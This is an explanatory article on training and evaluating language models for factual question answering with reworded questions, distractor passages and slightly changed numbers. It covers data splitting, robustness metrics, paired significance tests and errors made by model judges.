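# Training language models on adversarial paraphrases, distractor passages and near-miss numbers for factual question answering

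## What the three kinds of altered example are and why they are used

Factual question answering (factual QA) means answering questions that have a checkable answer, such as a date, a name or a length. A language model can answer from facts stored in its parameters during training, which is called closed-book QA, or from a passage supplied with the question. When a search system fetches the passage, the method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025), a survey of search across languages, presents RAG as a remedy for models' tendency to make facts up.

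How much retrieval helps depends on the search. Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, list weak search engines, corrupted document stores and deliberate attacks among the reasons that wrong passages reach a model. Retrieving more passages does not always help either. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes settings in which the right passage reached the model more often but answer scores fell.

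Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Data augmentation enlarges such a set by adding altered copies of its examples. The three alterations covered here are rewording the question, adding a passage that does not answer it, and changing a number slightly. Each makes models fail on questions they otherwise get right, and researchers hope that training on altered examples will stop the failures.

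### One example, altered three ways

A passage about an invented bridge reads, "The Aldery Bridge carries the coast road over the Senn estuary. It is 1,149 metres long." The question is "How long is the Aldery Bridge?" The question, passage and answer together form a seed example, the unaltered item that the altered examples are made from. The passage is called the gold passage because it contains the correct answer.

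| Alteration | What changes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1,149 metres |
| Paraphrase | The question becomes "What does the Aldery Bridge measure from end to end?" | 1,149 metres |
| Distractor passage | A second passage appears: "The Westmark Bridge is 1,194 metres long and carries a railway." | 1,149 metres |
| Numeric near-miss | The gold passage now reads "It is 1,194 metres long." | 1,194 metres |

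A paraphrase counts as adversarial if someone picks it because it tends to make a model fail, and not merely because it is different.

The Westmark passage is a hard distractor, one that looks as if it answers the question. It shares four words with the original question ("the", "bridge", "is", "long"), while the sentence that contains the answer shares only two. A passage about cheese would be an easy distractor. A passage stating that the *Aldery* Bridge is 1,194 metres long would contradict the gold passage rather than just distract from it, and it would no longer be obvious what the model should do. Won and colleagues put contradictions and misleading passages about other subjects into one class, and have their system decline to answer in both cases. That policy is reasonable for medicine, but it serves a different goal from getting the right answer despite the distractor.

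The near-miss swaps two digits, changing 1,149 to 1,194. Its relative distance, which is the difference between the two numbers divided by the original, is 45/1,149, or about 3.9%. The same change works in claim checking, where the model receives a statement and some evidence and returns a verdict. Given the original passage, the statement "The Aldery Bridge is 1,149 metres long" is true, but it becomes false if the number is changed to 1,194.

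### Holding an answer and changing it

The table's last column contains the distinction on which the whole method rests. Paraphrases and distractors are answer-preserving edits: the correct answer is the same afterwards, so the model should hold its answer. A changed number is usually an answer-changing edit, and the model should react. (Only usually, because the question "Is the bridge more than a kilometre long?" has the same answer at either length.)

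The model can go wrong in two corresponding ways. Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the altered one, $y$ the correct answer and $f$ the model's answer, and suppose the model answers the original correctly, so that $f(x) = y(x)$.

- Oversensitivity is reacting to what does not matter: $y(x') = y(x)$, but $f(x') \neq f(x)$.
- Undersensitivity is ignoring what does: $y(x') \neq y(x)$, but $f(x') = f(x)$.

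*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives similar definitions for image classifiers, but its definitions also limit the size of the edit.

Undersensitivity is a more serious fault than it sounds. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, searched for changes to a question that removed its answer from the passage but did not change the model's answer. One question asked which city in Victoria is called the cricket ground of Australia, and the model answered Melbourne with a probability of 0.63. When they replaced "Australia" with "the Delhi Metro Rail Corporation Limited", the model still answered Melbourne, and the probability rose to 0.75. With a large enough search, they found a successful attack of this general kind for up to 95% of the questions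 they tried.

### The failures behind the method

The line of work began with distractors. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, took SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and added one misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph they tested. Their procedure, AddSent, has four steps:

1. Alter the question so that it asks about something else, by replacing adjectives and nouns with their opposites and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
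2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Pay crowdworkers to fix the grammar and to discard any sentence that contradicts the correct answer.

AddSent then tries each approved sentence on the model under test and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score (a measure, out of 100, of word overlap between the given and the correct answer) fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The model that did best on the ordinary questions fell from 81.1 to 39.4. Choosing an approved sentence at random, which requires no access to the model, still lowered that model's score to 49.8.

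People did much better. Their score fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent, and only to 89.2 with the randomly picked sentence. The second comparison is the fairer one, since AddSent takes the worst of several attempts and people slip now and then whatever they are reading. In the four models that Jia and Liang examined most closely, 96.6% of the failures were answers lifted from the added sentence. So the sentences really were the cause. (Jia and Liang also trained a model on such sentences, with gains that proved narrow.)

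By the definitions above, an AddSent failure is oversensitivity, because the model changes its answer when it should have kept it. Jia and Liang, however, call the fault "overstability", because the model treats a sentence about a different quarterback or bridge as though it were about the right one. Their term describes the cause of the error rather than the symptom. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese test set, follows their usage, with paraphrased questions in its "over-sensitivity" part and trap passages in its "over-stability" part.

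Jia and Liang considered paraphrases but decided against them because most edits to a sentence change its meaning and precise paraphrasing by machine was too difficult. Language models have since made it much easier. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write rewordings that cause other models to make mistakes, and counted failures only on questions that the tested model had first answered correctly. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, one rewording per question turned 40% of the right answers of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, into wrong ones. For GPT-5 the figure was 10%. With five rewordings per question, at least one caused an error on 87% of these questions for Qwen2.5-3B and 26% for GPT-5. A language model judged whether each rewording kept the meaning, so some of these errors probably came from rewordings that changed it, though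 the judge would have to be very inaccurate for this to explain the whole 40%.

The evidence on changed numbers comes from claim checking. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, give the example of a true claim that US unemployment fell to 3.5% in February 2020. They changed "3.5%" to "six percent" and left the evidence as it was, and the model still returned "true". How often models make this mistake depends heavily on the kind of edit. GPT-5.4 Pro, a frontier model, correctly rejected 90% of originally true claims when a random value of the same length replaced the real one. Its average across all six kinds of edit was 74%, lowered mainly by negated values and by claims with "#" symbols in place of the number, neither of which is a near-miss. Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, rejected 87% of the claims with random values and 70% of those with wrong values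 whose format had also switched between digits and words. Strong models therefore catch most changed numbers when they have the right evidence. But a random replacement can be far from the original, and a near-miss such as 1,194 for 1,149 may well be harder to spot.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning data leaves both faults in place

One might expect plain fine-tuning on plenty of correct questions and answers to cure all this. The trouble is what such data rewards. In a typical set each fact appears in one wording, next to a passage that answers the question, with the correct number in it. Several crude rules get full marks on the Aldery Bridge:

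- Copy the only length in the passage. The distractor breaks this rule, because now there are two lengths.
- If the question contains the word "long", copy the number in the sentence that also contains "long". The paraphrase breaks this one, because "long" is gone from the question.
- Repeat the length memorised for this bridge. This survives both the paraphrase and the distractor, and fails when the passage says 1,194.

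In claim checking, a fourth rule is to answer "true" whenever the claim and evidence share nearly all their words. A near-miss exposes this rule by changing only one word. The best reason for using three kinds of alteration is that no single kind exposes all four rules.

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, tested whether models pick up such rules. They built pairs of questions from SQuAD. One version of each pair required the model to recognise a paraphrase. In the other, they deleted the competing sentences, so that a "when" question, for example, could be answered by finding the only date. They varied the share of easy versions in the training data. BiDAF, an older reading model, scored 69 F1 on the hard versions when it was trained on no easy ones, and 55 when 90% of its training data was easy. BERT, a stronger model, also learned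 the easy versions sooner, reaching 90 F1 on its training questions after about 250 steps, compared with 350 for the hard ones. Once a model answers most of its training questions correctly by a shortcut, further training does little to replace the shortcut with a better method.

Real training data is also messier than the bridge example, which makes the problem worse. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) point out that retrieved passages often don't support the answers paired with them in training data. A model that must produce the right answer anyway learns to disregard the passage. They replaced the answer in a passage with a false one and measured how often models followed the passage, as they should when the task is to answer from it. After ordinary fine-tuning, T5 XXL, a model with 13 billion parameters, followed the passage 37%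 of the time. It did so 69% of the time after fine-tuning on data that had far fewer mismatched passages but still no altered answers. Fine-tuning on the ordinary data also left models worse than before at ignoring irrelevant passages.

Aarnes and Setty fine-tuned Qwen3-8B only on unaltered numerical claims. Its accuracy on true claims rose from 86% to 96%, but its accuracy on the same claims edited to be false fell from 63% to 9%. The training had worsened the model's failure to detect these edits by teaching it something close to "this claim looks familiar, so it is true".

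### Why training against one fault can worsen the other

If the fine-tuning data contains only paraphrases and distractors, the right answer stays the same in every altered example. A model can then get all of them right by never changing its answer, and nothing in the data penalises it for keeping its answer when a number changes.

In Tramèr and colleagues' more exact version of this argument, the trade-off arises when the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. The paraphrase of the bridge question replaces half of its words without changing the answer, while the near-miss changes the answer by swapping two digits. A model that keeps its answer through every edit up to the size of the paraphrase will therefore keep it through the near-miss too. They demonstrated the problem on images of handwritten digits, using a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test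 images, no change below a certain size could alter its output. When they made changes below that size by hand that turned one digit into another according to human judges, the classifier agreed with the judges 12% of the time. Fine-tuning on a few thousand paraphrases requires much less than invariance to every edit of a given size, so this result is a reason to test language models for the same problem but doesn't prove that such training harms them.

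The harm does show up in text. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences altered by random synonym swaps. The success rate of synonym attacks, which make the model change its verdict when it should not (fickleness), fell from 36% to 11%. The success rate of antonym attacks, where the model keeps its verdict when it should change it (obstinacy), rose from 56% to 63%. A milder training method cut the success rate of synonym attacks to 22% and left that of antonym attacks about the same, so the damage seems to depend on how strong the training is.

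Something similar can happen with added context. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, only on questions accompanied by a misleading hint. Its accuracy with misleading hints rose from 54% to 63%, but its accuracy with *correct* hints fell from 79% to 56%. Qwen3-4B, another small model, lost less than three points with correct hints. A misleading hint differs from a passage about another bridge, but a RAG system that became this much worse at using correct passages would be of little use.

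The loss can also be easy to miss. In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) studied networks that find the cheapest set of links connecting all the points of a graph, a problem where one can prove whether an edit changes the answer. They trained a network to ignore extra pieces attached in a way that could not matter. Its response to extra pieces that did matter fell from 97.6% to between 66% and 79%, depending on the training method, while its response to a changed value inside the original graph stayed near 99.5%. If language models behave the same way, a model trained to ignore distractors could still respond to a change from 1,149 to 1,194 but fail to respond to a newly added passage that contained the answer, and a test that only changed numbers would not reveal this failure.

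The trade-off is not inevitable. Welbl and colleagues trained models against undersensitivity and found that scores on AddSent, which tests for the opposite problem, also rose. Chen and colleagues trained on synonyms and antonyms together, which lowered the success rate of antonym attacks on BERT from 57% to 34% and of synonym attacks from 37% to 26%. Training on synonyms alone, however, had lowered the rate for synonym attacks much further, to 11%.

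## Setting aside unseen questions and choosing the scores

To test whether such training works, researchers need questions whose answers can't be learned from the training data. They should set these questions aside before altering any examples, because every altered example still contains the fact it was based on.

Suppose they instead make the four versions of the Aldery Bridge example and of a thousand other seeds first, then pool everything and put a random fifth in the test set. If one Aldery version lands in the test set, there is a 99.2% chance ($1 - 0.2^3$) that at least one of the other three is in the training data. A model that has only memorised the bridge's length can then pass the paraphrase and distractor tests.

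*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, recommends as a general rule splitting the data first and augmenting only the training part. Here the test set also needs altered examples, made from its own seeds, because the test is about altered questions. It should include the unaltered originals too. Without them, nobody would notice if the model had merely got used to some quirk of the altered ones.

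Distractors create a less obvious leak. If the Westmark Bridge is itself a test seed, a model trained on the Aldery example with the Westmark passage attached has already seen the Westmark's length. A safe order of work is:

1. Group all seeds that share a fact or a passage.
2. Assign whole groups to training, validation or test. (The validation set is for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training.)
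3. Choose the distractors for each part only from passages in that part.
4. Make the altered examples within each part, and leave the test set alone until the end.

Aarnes and Setty made their edits inside existing splits for this reason. They also used VitaminC, a dataset that pairs claims with Wikipedia sentences from before and after a revision and keeps each article within a single split. They sampled whole revisions so that both members of a pair stayed together.

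According to *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), what counts as a separate case depends on what will be new when the model is in use. Six hundred brain-wave recordings from 30 people count as 30 cases if the model is meant for new people. Likewise, a thousand seed questions in four versions each count as a thousand cases. Repeating a bad split many times doesn't help, because the scores will be consistent but still too high.

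Removing duplicates afterwards is also unreliable. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) collected training items that posed the same programming problem as a test item in a different form. When they ran the filters that AI developers have published, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of these items.

### Levels of separation

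"New" can mean several things, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest.

| What is new in the test | Example | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a trained question | "Give the Aldery Bridge's length." | The model connects a new wording with a trained answer | It may have memorised the answer |
| Question on a trained passage | "Which estuary does the bridge cross?" | It learned more than one answer | It may have memorised the passage |
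| Fact and passage | The length of a bridge absent from training | The skill extends beyond the trained facts | It may depend on habits of this dataset |
| Dataset | Questions by other writers about other sources | The skill survives a change of style | The edits may be of the same kind |
| Type of edit | Training on swapped digits, testing on numbers written as words | It learned more than the look of one edit | Other edits may still work |
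| Language | The same test in Spanish | The skill is not tied to English wording | More distant languages may differ |

A question counts as unseen here only if its fact, its passage and all its rewordings were absent from the fine-tuning data, which rules out the top two rows. Tests of a new type of edit or a new language should also use new facts, since otherwise a model could succeed by memory. In closed-book QA, training on other bridges can't teach a model the length of a bridge that was never in its training data, so gains on new facts can only come from facts it learned before fine-tuning.

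An overall score can hide how much worse a model does on questions unlike those it was trained on. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three datasets with random splits and no exact duplicates. For 28% to 34% of the test questions they checked, the training set contained a paraphrase with the same answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, a closed-book version of the language model BART scored 26.5% overall. It scored 67.6% on the repeated questions, 10.2% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 0.8% on questions with new answers. Part of this fall occurs because rare answers are harder anyway. FiD, a system that reads 100 retrieved passages, fell much less, scoring 71.3%, 48.3% and 34.5% on the same three groups.

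Scores on new questions from the same dataset may still overstate a model's ability. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained the open model Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Accuracy stayed flat on a related benchmark, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 started near chance there. The gain on the half left out of training is enough reason to include a second dataset.

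### Scores for rewordings

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how stable accuracy is when questions are reworded. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 0.54 across its models on both the first and the last paraphrase of each question, but few of those models had stable accuracy from one paraphrase to another.

Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers wording $j$ of question $i$ correctly and 0 if not. There are $N$ questions with $K$ wordings each, and wording 1 is the original.

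- Accuracy per paraphrase is the share of all answers that are right, here counting the original as one of the wordings: $\frac{1}{NK}\sum_i\sum_j c_{ij}$.
- Robust accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly in every tested wording: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\prod_j c_{ij}$.
- Accuracy on at least one wording is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\max_j c_{ij}$.
- Worst-case error over $k$ paraphrases is the share of questions, among those answered correctly in the original wording, that at least one of $k$ paraphrases turns wrong: $\sum_i c_{i1}\left(1-\prod_{j=2}^{k+1}c_{ij}\right)\big/\sum_i c_{i1}$.

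Here are invented results for ten questions with three wordings each:

| Question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 3 | ✓ ✓ ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 4 | ✓ ✓ ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 5 | ✓ ✗ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 6 | ✓ ✗ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✗ |
| 7 | ✗ ✓ ✓ | ✗ ✗ ✓ |
| 8 | ✓ ✓ ✗ | ✗ ✗ ✗ |
| 9 | ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✗ ✗ ✗ |
| 10 | ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✗ ✗ ✗ |

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per paraphrase | 18/30 (60%) | 18/30 (60%) |
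| Robust accuracy | 2/10 (20%) | 5/10 (50%) |
| Accuracy on at least one wording | 8/10 (80%) | 7/10 (70%) |
| Worst-case error over two paraphrases | 5/7 (71%) | 1/6 (17%) |

The model gives as many right answers as before, but they are now concentrated on fewer questions. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model they fine-tuned, where robust accuracy rose more than accuracy per paraphrase and accuracy on at least one wording fell. Someone who asks once, in a random wording, still has a 60% chance of a right answer, so the change helps only people who need answers that don't depend on the wording. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) adds that a given accuracy allows only certain levels of consistency. Eighteen right answers can fill at most six rows of the table, so the model's five full rows are close to the maximum.

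Robust accuracy also falls as the number of wordings grows. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each wording correctly would score 73% with three wordings and 43% with eight, so a comparison needs the same wordings for both models. The denominator of worst-case error depends on the model. In Yu and colleagues' test on SimpleQuestions, it was 2,106 questions for Qwen2.5-3B and 5,437 for GPT-5. A before-and-after comparison is fairer if it uses only questions that both models got right in the original wording.

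### Scores for distractors and numbers

The accuracy drop with distractors is $A_{\text{gold}} - A_{\text{gold+distractor}}$, where both accuracies are measured on the same questions. The results should include both accuracies because the drop alone can be misleading. For example, if training lowers accuracy without distractors from 80% to 70% and leaves accuracy with them at 60%, the drop halves although neither accuracy has improved.

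For answer-changing edits the main score is pair accuracy. With $M$ pairs of an original $x_m$ and an altered input $x'_m$, it is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[f(x_m)=y(x_m)]\;\mathbb{1}[f(x'_m)=y(x'_m)].$$

If each pair has one true and one false verdict, a model that always answers "true" gets half the items right and none of the pairs. When Aarnes and Setty tested an untuned Qwen3-8B on VitaminC, it got 91% of items right but 84% of pairs. They also counted wrong confirmations and wrong rejections separately, which shows whether a model leans towards "true".

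To see whether near-misses are harder than wild replacements, one can group the altered examples by relative distance, $\delta_i = |v'_i - v_i|/|v_i|$, where $v_i$ is the original number and $v'_i$ the altered one. Accuracy in a band $B$ is then

$$A(B)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\delta_i\in B]\,c_i}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\delta_i\in B]},$$

with $c_i$ equal to 1 for a right answer. Aarnes and Setty set the boundaries at 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%, and could compute a distance for 83% of their altered claims. The measure suits lengths and prices better than dates: changing 1994 to 1949 is a distance of only 2.3%, but an error of 45 years.

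### Models to compare against

A fine-tuned model can score higher than the untuned model simply because fine-tuning on any questions teaches the answer format and the style of the dataset. To isolate the effect of the altered examples, researchers should compare with the same starting model fine-tuned on clean data only. They should also compare with the untuned model, because clean fine-tuning can make a model worse, as it did in Aarnes and Setty's experiment, and almost any other training would then look good by comparison.

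Both models should also get the same amount of training. A thousand seeds in four versions make 4,000 examples, so a clean-only model trained on the thousand originals trains on only a quarter as many. Giving it 3,000 more clean seeds adds facts that aren't in the other model's training data. Repeating the same thousand four times keeps the facts equal but encourages memorising, so it is better to run both controls. When Aarnes and Setty compared training on two datasets, they drew 16,000 of VitaminC's 77,568 examples to be comparable with the other dataset's 17,258.

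To test whether the altered examples need to be adversarial, a further control trains a model on ordinary paraphrases and unrelated passages in the same quantity. If that model does as well as the one trained on adversarial examples, the search for difficult examples added nothing.

### Testing whether the difference is real

Both models answer the same questions, which makes a paired test possible. McNemar's test uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. Let $b$ be the number that only the clean-trained model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the model trained on altered examples gets right. The statistic, in the form that *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses, is

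$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

McNemar's test compares two models on the same questions using the statistic $(|b-c|-1)^2/(b+c)$, where $b$ is the number of questions only the first model answers correctly and $c$ is the number only the second does. If the models are equally good, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Suppose the first model answers 350 of 500 unseen questions correctly and the second answers 370. If $b=30$ and $c=50$, the statistic is 4.5 and the p-value is about 0.03. If $b=90$ and $c=110$, the statistic is 1.8 and the p-value is about 0.18, because a net gain of 20 is unremarkable when exactly one model is right on 200 questions.

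For small counts, *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) uses an exact version of the test that treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss. In the invented table, three questions became robust and none stopped being robust. Chance alone would make all three disagreements go that way one time in eight, so ten questions are far too few to rule it out.

McNemar's test assumes independent cases, and three wordings of one question are not independent. It suits robust accuracy, where each question counts once. For accuracy per paraphrase, one can average within each group of related wordings and run a paired t-test on the averages, as *Please Reach Out* (2026) does. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a clustered standard error instead. If $d_{ij}$ is the difference between the two models' scores on wording $j$ of question $i$, $\bar d$ the average difference and $n$ the number of wordings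 in total, it comes to

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i\Big(\sum_j (d_{ij}-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, correcting for clustering tripled the standard error of a model's score. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the same approach to comparisons of more than two models.

These tests compare two particular trained models, so they don't account for variation between training runs. A second model trained with the same recipe might score differently. Aarnes and Setty, for example, ran each configuration once.

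### Unreadable replies

Some replies contain no usable answer, and dropping them can reverse a comparison between models. If an untuned model gives 60 usable answers to 100 questions and 54 are right, it scores 90% on the usable answers and 54% overall. A fine-tuned model that gives 100 usable answers, 85 of them right, scores 85% either way, so it looks worse than the untuned model when unusable replies are dropped and much better when they count as wrong.

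*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, scores replies without a readable answer as wrong, so that a model cannot raise its accuracy by skipping hard items. But the score then depends on both knowledge and following the answer format. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) therefore counts such replies as errors and repeats each comparison without the affected documents. Aarnes and Setty add a count limited to questions where both models gave a readable verdict. The clean-trained control also helps, since it has usually learned the format too.

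### Errors of model judges

Free-form answers need a grader, which is often another language model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out how its mistakes distort the score. If $\theta$ is the true accuracy, $q_1$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects, the measured accuracy is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

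With $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.7$, true accuracies of 60% and 80% are measured as 66% and 78%, so a gain of 20 points shrinks to 12. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction $\theta = (p+q_0-1)/(q_0+q_1-1)$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, which requires people to label a sample of answers to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$.

The problem is worse if the judge treats the two models differently, which could easily happen when fine-tuning has changed how answers are phrased. Suppose true accuracy rises from 60% to 65%. If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are both 0.9 for the old model's answers, but 0.8 and 0.95 for the new one's, measured accuracy falls from 58% to 54%. Fiedler found a real case, on biology questions, in which applying a correction estimated from one model's answers to both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The human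 labels should therefore cover answers from each model.

Judges that compare answers with a reference tend to be too strict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) counted 66 wrongly rejected answers and 5 wrongly accepted ones among 624, mostly where the list of acceptable answers was incomplete. Such errors have a larger effect on robust accuracy. If a judge rejects 10% of right answers at random, it will fail 27% of the questions that a model got right in all three wordings.

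Changed numbers are hard to grade because the correct answer may contradict what the judge model learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with plausible wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 99% to 77%, while GPT-5's fell by about one point. The judges often rejected answers that matched the new reference. A judge might similarly reject "1,194 metres" for a famous bridge, even if the passage had been altered to give that figure. Judges can also miss small errors. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Doddapaneni and colleagues in which judges missed, on average, more than half of the errors inserted deliberately. It is safer to grade numerical answers with a program that extracts the number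 and its unit and compares them with the reference.

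## Writing adversarial paraphrases and training on them

With the test questions set aside, the training questions can be reworded. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Generate several rewordings of each training question, usually with a language model.
2. Discard those that no longer ask the same thing.
3. Put the rest to a model that answered the original question correctly, and keep the ones it now gets wrong.
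4. Pair each of these with the answer to the original question.
5. Fine-tune on the pairs, mixed with unaltered examples.

Reusing the original answer saves a lot of labelling, but it works only if the rewording really does ask the same question.

### Near-copies and drifted questions

Rewording "How long is the Aldery Bridge?" as "How wide is the Senn estuary where the Aldery Bridge crosses it?" changes the meaning. Part of a bridge usually stands on land, so the estuary is probably narrower than the bridge's 1,149 metres, and the passage doesn't give its width. If the new question enters the training data with "1,149 metres" as its answer, the model learns to copy the only length in the passage whatever the question is. "What is the length of the Aldery Bridge?" avoids this risk, but a model that can answer the original will nearly always answer this version too, so it learns little from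 it.

Yu and colleagues measured this tension by giving several models the same instruction to paraphrase TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, judged whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning. A higher diversity score means more varied wording.

| Paraphrasing model | Meaning kept | Mean diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7% | 0.48 |
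| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.0% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 0.88 |

Qwen3-8B mostly wrote near-copies of the question, and Qwen2.5-3B changed the question's meaning about a third of the time. The two larger models mostly avoided the problem, although DeepSeek-V3 graded its own paraphrases.

Keeping only the rewordings that cause errors raises the share of drifted questions, because the model's answer to a drifted question is nearly always marked wrong. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 candidates keep the original meaning and the model answers 20% of those incorrectly, while its answers to the 100 drifted ones differ from the original answer 90% of the time. Selecting for errors then keeps 180 good rewordings and 90 drifted ones, so the drifted share rises from a tenth to a third. If a judge first removes 80% of the drifted candidates, and 5% of the good ones by mistake,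 the drifted share after selection is 18 in 189, or just under 10%, which is about the same as in the original candidates.

Older filters were cruder than a language model with written criteria. Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, kept only rewordings of SQuAD questions that scored above 0.95 on an automatic measure of similarity. People then rated 3,000 of these and judged the meaning to be the same in only 78.1% of their ratings.

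### Training a paraphraser: Hallucination-R1

Yu and colleagues trained their paraphraser, starting from Qwen2.5-3B, rather than relying on a prompt alone. The target was another copy of the same model, which had to answer from memory. They trained the paraphraser on about 7,000 SimpleQuestions items that the target answered correctly in their original wording. The target always gave its most likely answer rather than sampling at random, so any change in its answer came from the change in the question.

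The paraphraser's instructions forbade any change to names, times, places or numbers. They suggested double negatives, nested clauses, archaic phrasing and other ways to make a question harder to follow without changing its meaning.

They trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of rewordings for each question, each rewording receives a reward, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point.

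The first of the two training stages teaches the model to vary its wording without changing the question. Its reward is

$$R_{\text{stab}} = R_{\text{consis}} + \lambda_{\text{div}}R_{\text{div}},$$

where $R_{\text{consis}}$ is 1 if DeepSeek-V3 judges the meaning to be the same, and $\lambda_{\text{div}}$ is set to 1. A rewording that fails this check gets a total reward of zero, however varied it is. This is the "hard gate", and it applies in both stages. If meaning were only one more term in the sum, the paraphraser could make up for losing it by drifting to a question that the target was sure to get "wrong".

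The diversity term $R_{\text{div}}$ compares the accepted rewordings in a group with one another, by their shared word sequences and by the closeness of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning). It ranks them from most to least similar to the rest. With ranks counted from 0 and $|Y|$ accepted rewordings,

$$R_{\text{div}} = \frac{\text{rank}}{|Y|-1}.$$

The score compares each rewording with the rest of the group, not with the original question, so a near-copy of the original can still score well if the other rewordings are all much less similar to it.

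In the second stage, the target answers each accepted rewording and DeepSeek-V3 compares the answer with the reference. $R_{\text{halluc}}$ is 0 for a match, 1 for a partial match, such as an abbreviation or a broader category, and 2 for a wrong answer. The reward becomes

$$R_{\text{train}} = \begin{cases} R_{\text{stab}} + R_{\text{halluc}} & \text{if } R_{\text{halluc}} \neq 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } R_{\text{halluc}} = 0.\end{cases}$$

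Here is how four rewordings of the bridge question would score, with invented answers from the target:

| Rewording | Same meaning? | Target's answer | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the length of the Aldery Bridge?" | Yes | 1,149 metres | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 |
| "What does the Aldery Bridge measure from end to end?" | Yes | 1,149 metres | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0 |
| "Over what distance does the Aldery Bridge run?" | Yes | The Senn estuary | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
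| "How wide is the Senn estuary where the Aldery Bridge crosses it?" | No | 900 metres | 0 | 0 |

The order of the stages matters because a paraphraser that often changes the meaning would receive almost no credit under the second reward and so have little to learn from. After the first stage, the paraphraser kept the meaning in 80.4% of its TruthfulQA rewordings, up from 64.7%. After the second, it kept the meaning in 87.5%, with a diversity score of 0.93. The second reward has a weakness: it gives credit for partial matches, so a rewording that merely leads the target to abbreviate a correct answer is also rewarded.

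### How often the paraphrases cause errors

Yu and colleagues then tested the trained paraphraser on eight models, some much larger than the one it had trained against. They also used questions from outside its training set, including those in PopQA, a set of 14,267 short factual questions. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, counting only paraphrases that the judge accepted.

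| Model answering | SimpleQuestions, one paraphrase | SimpleQuestions, any of five | PopQA, one paraphrase | PopQA, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.12% | 86.70% | 37.60% | 82.20% |
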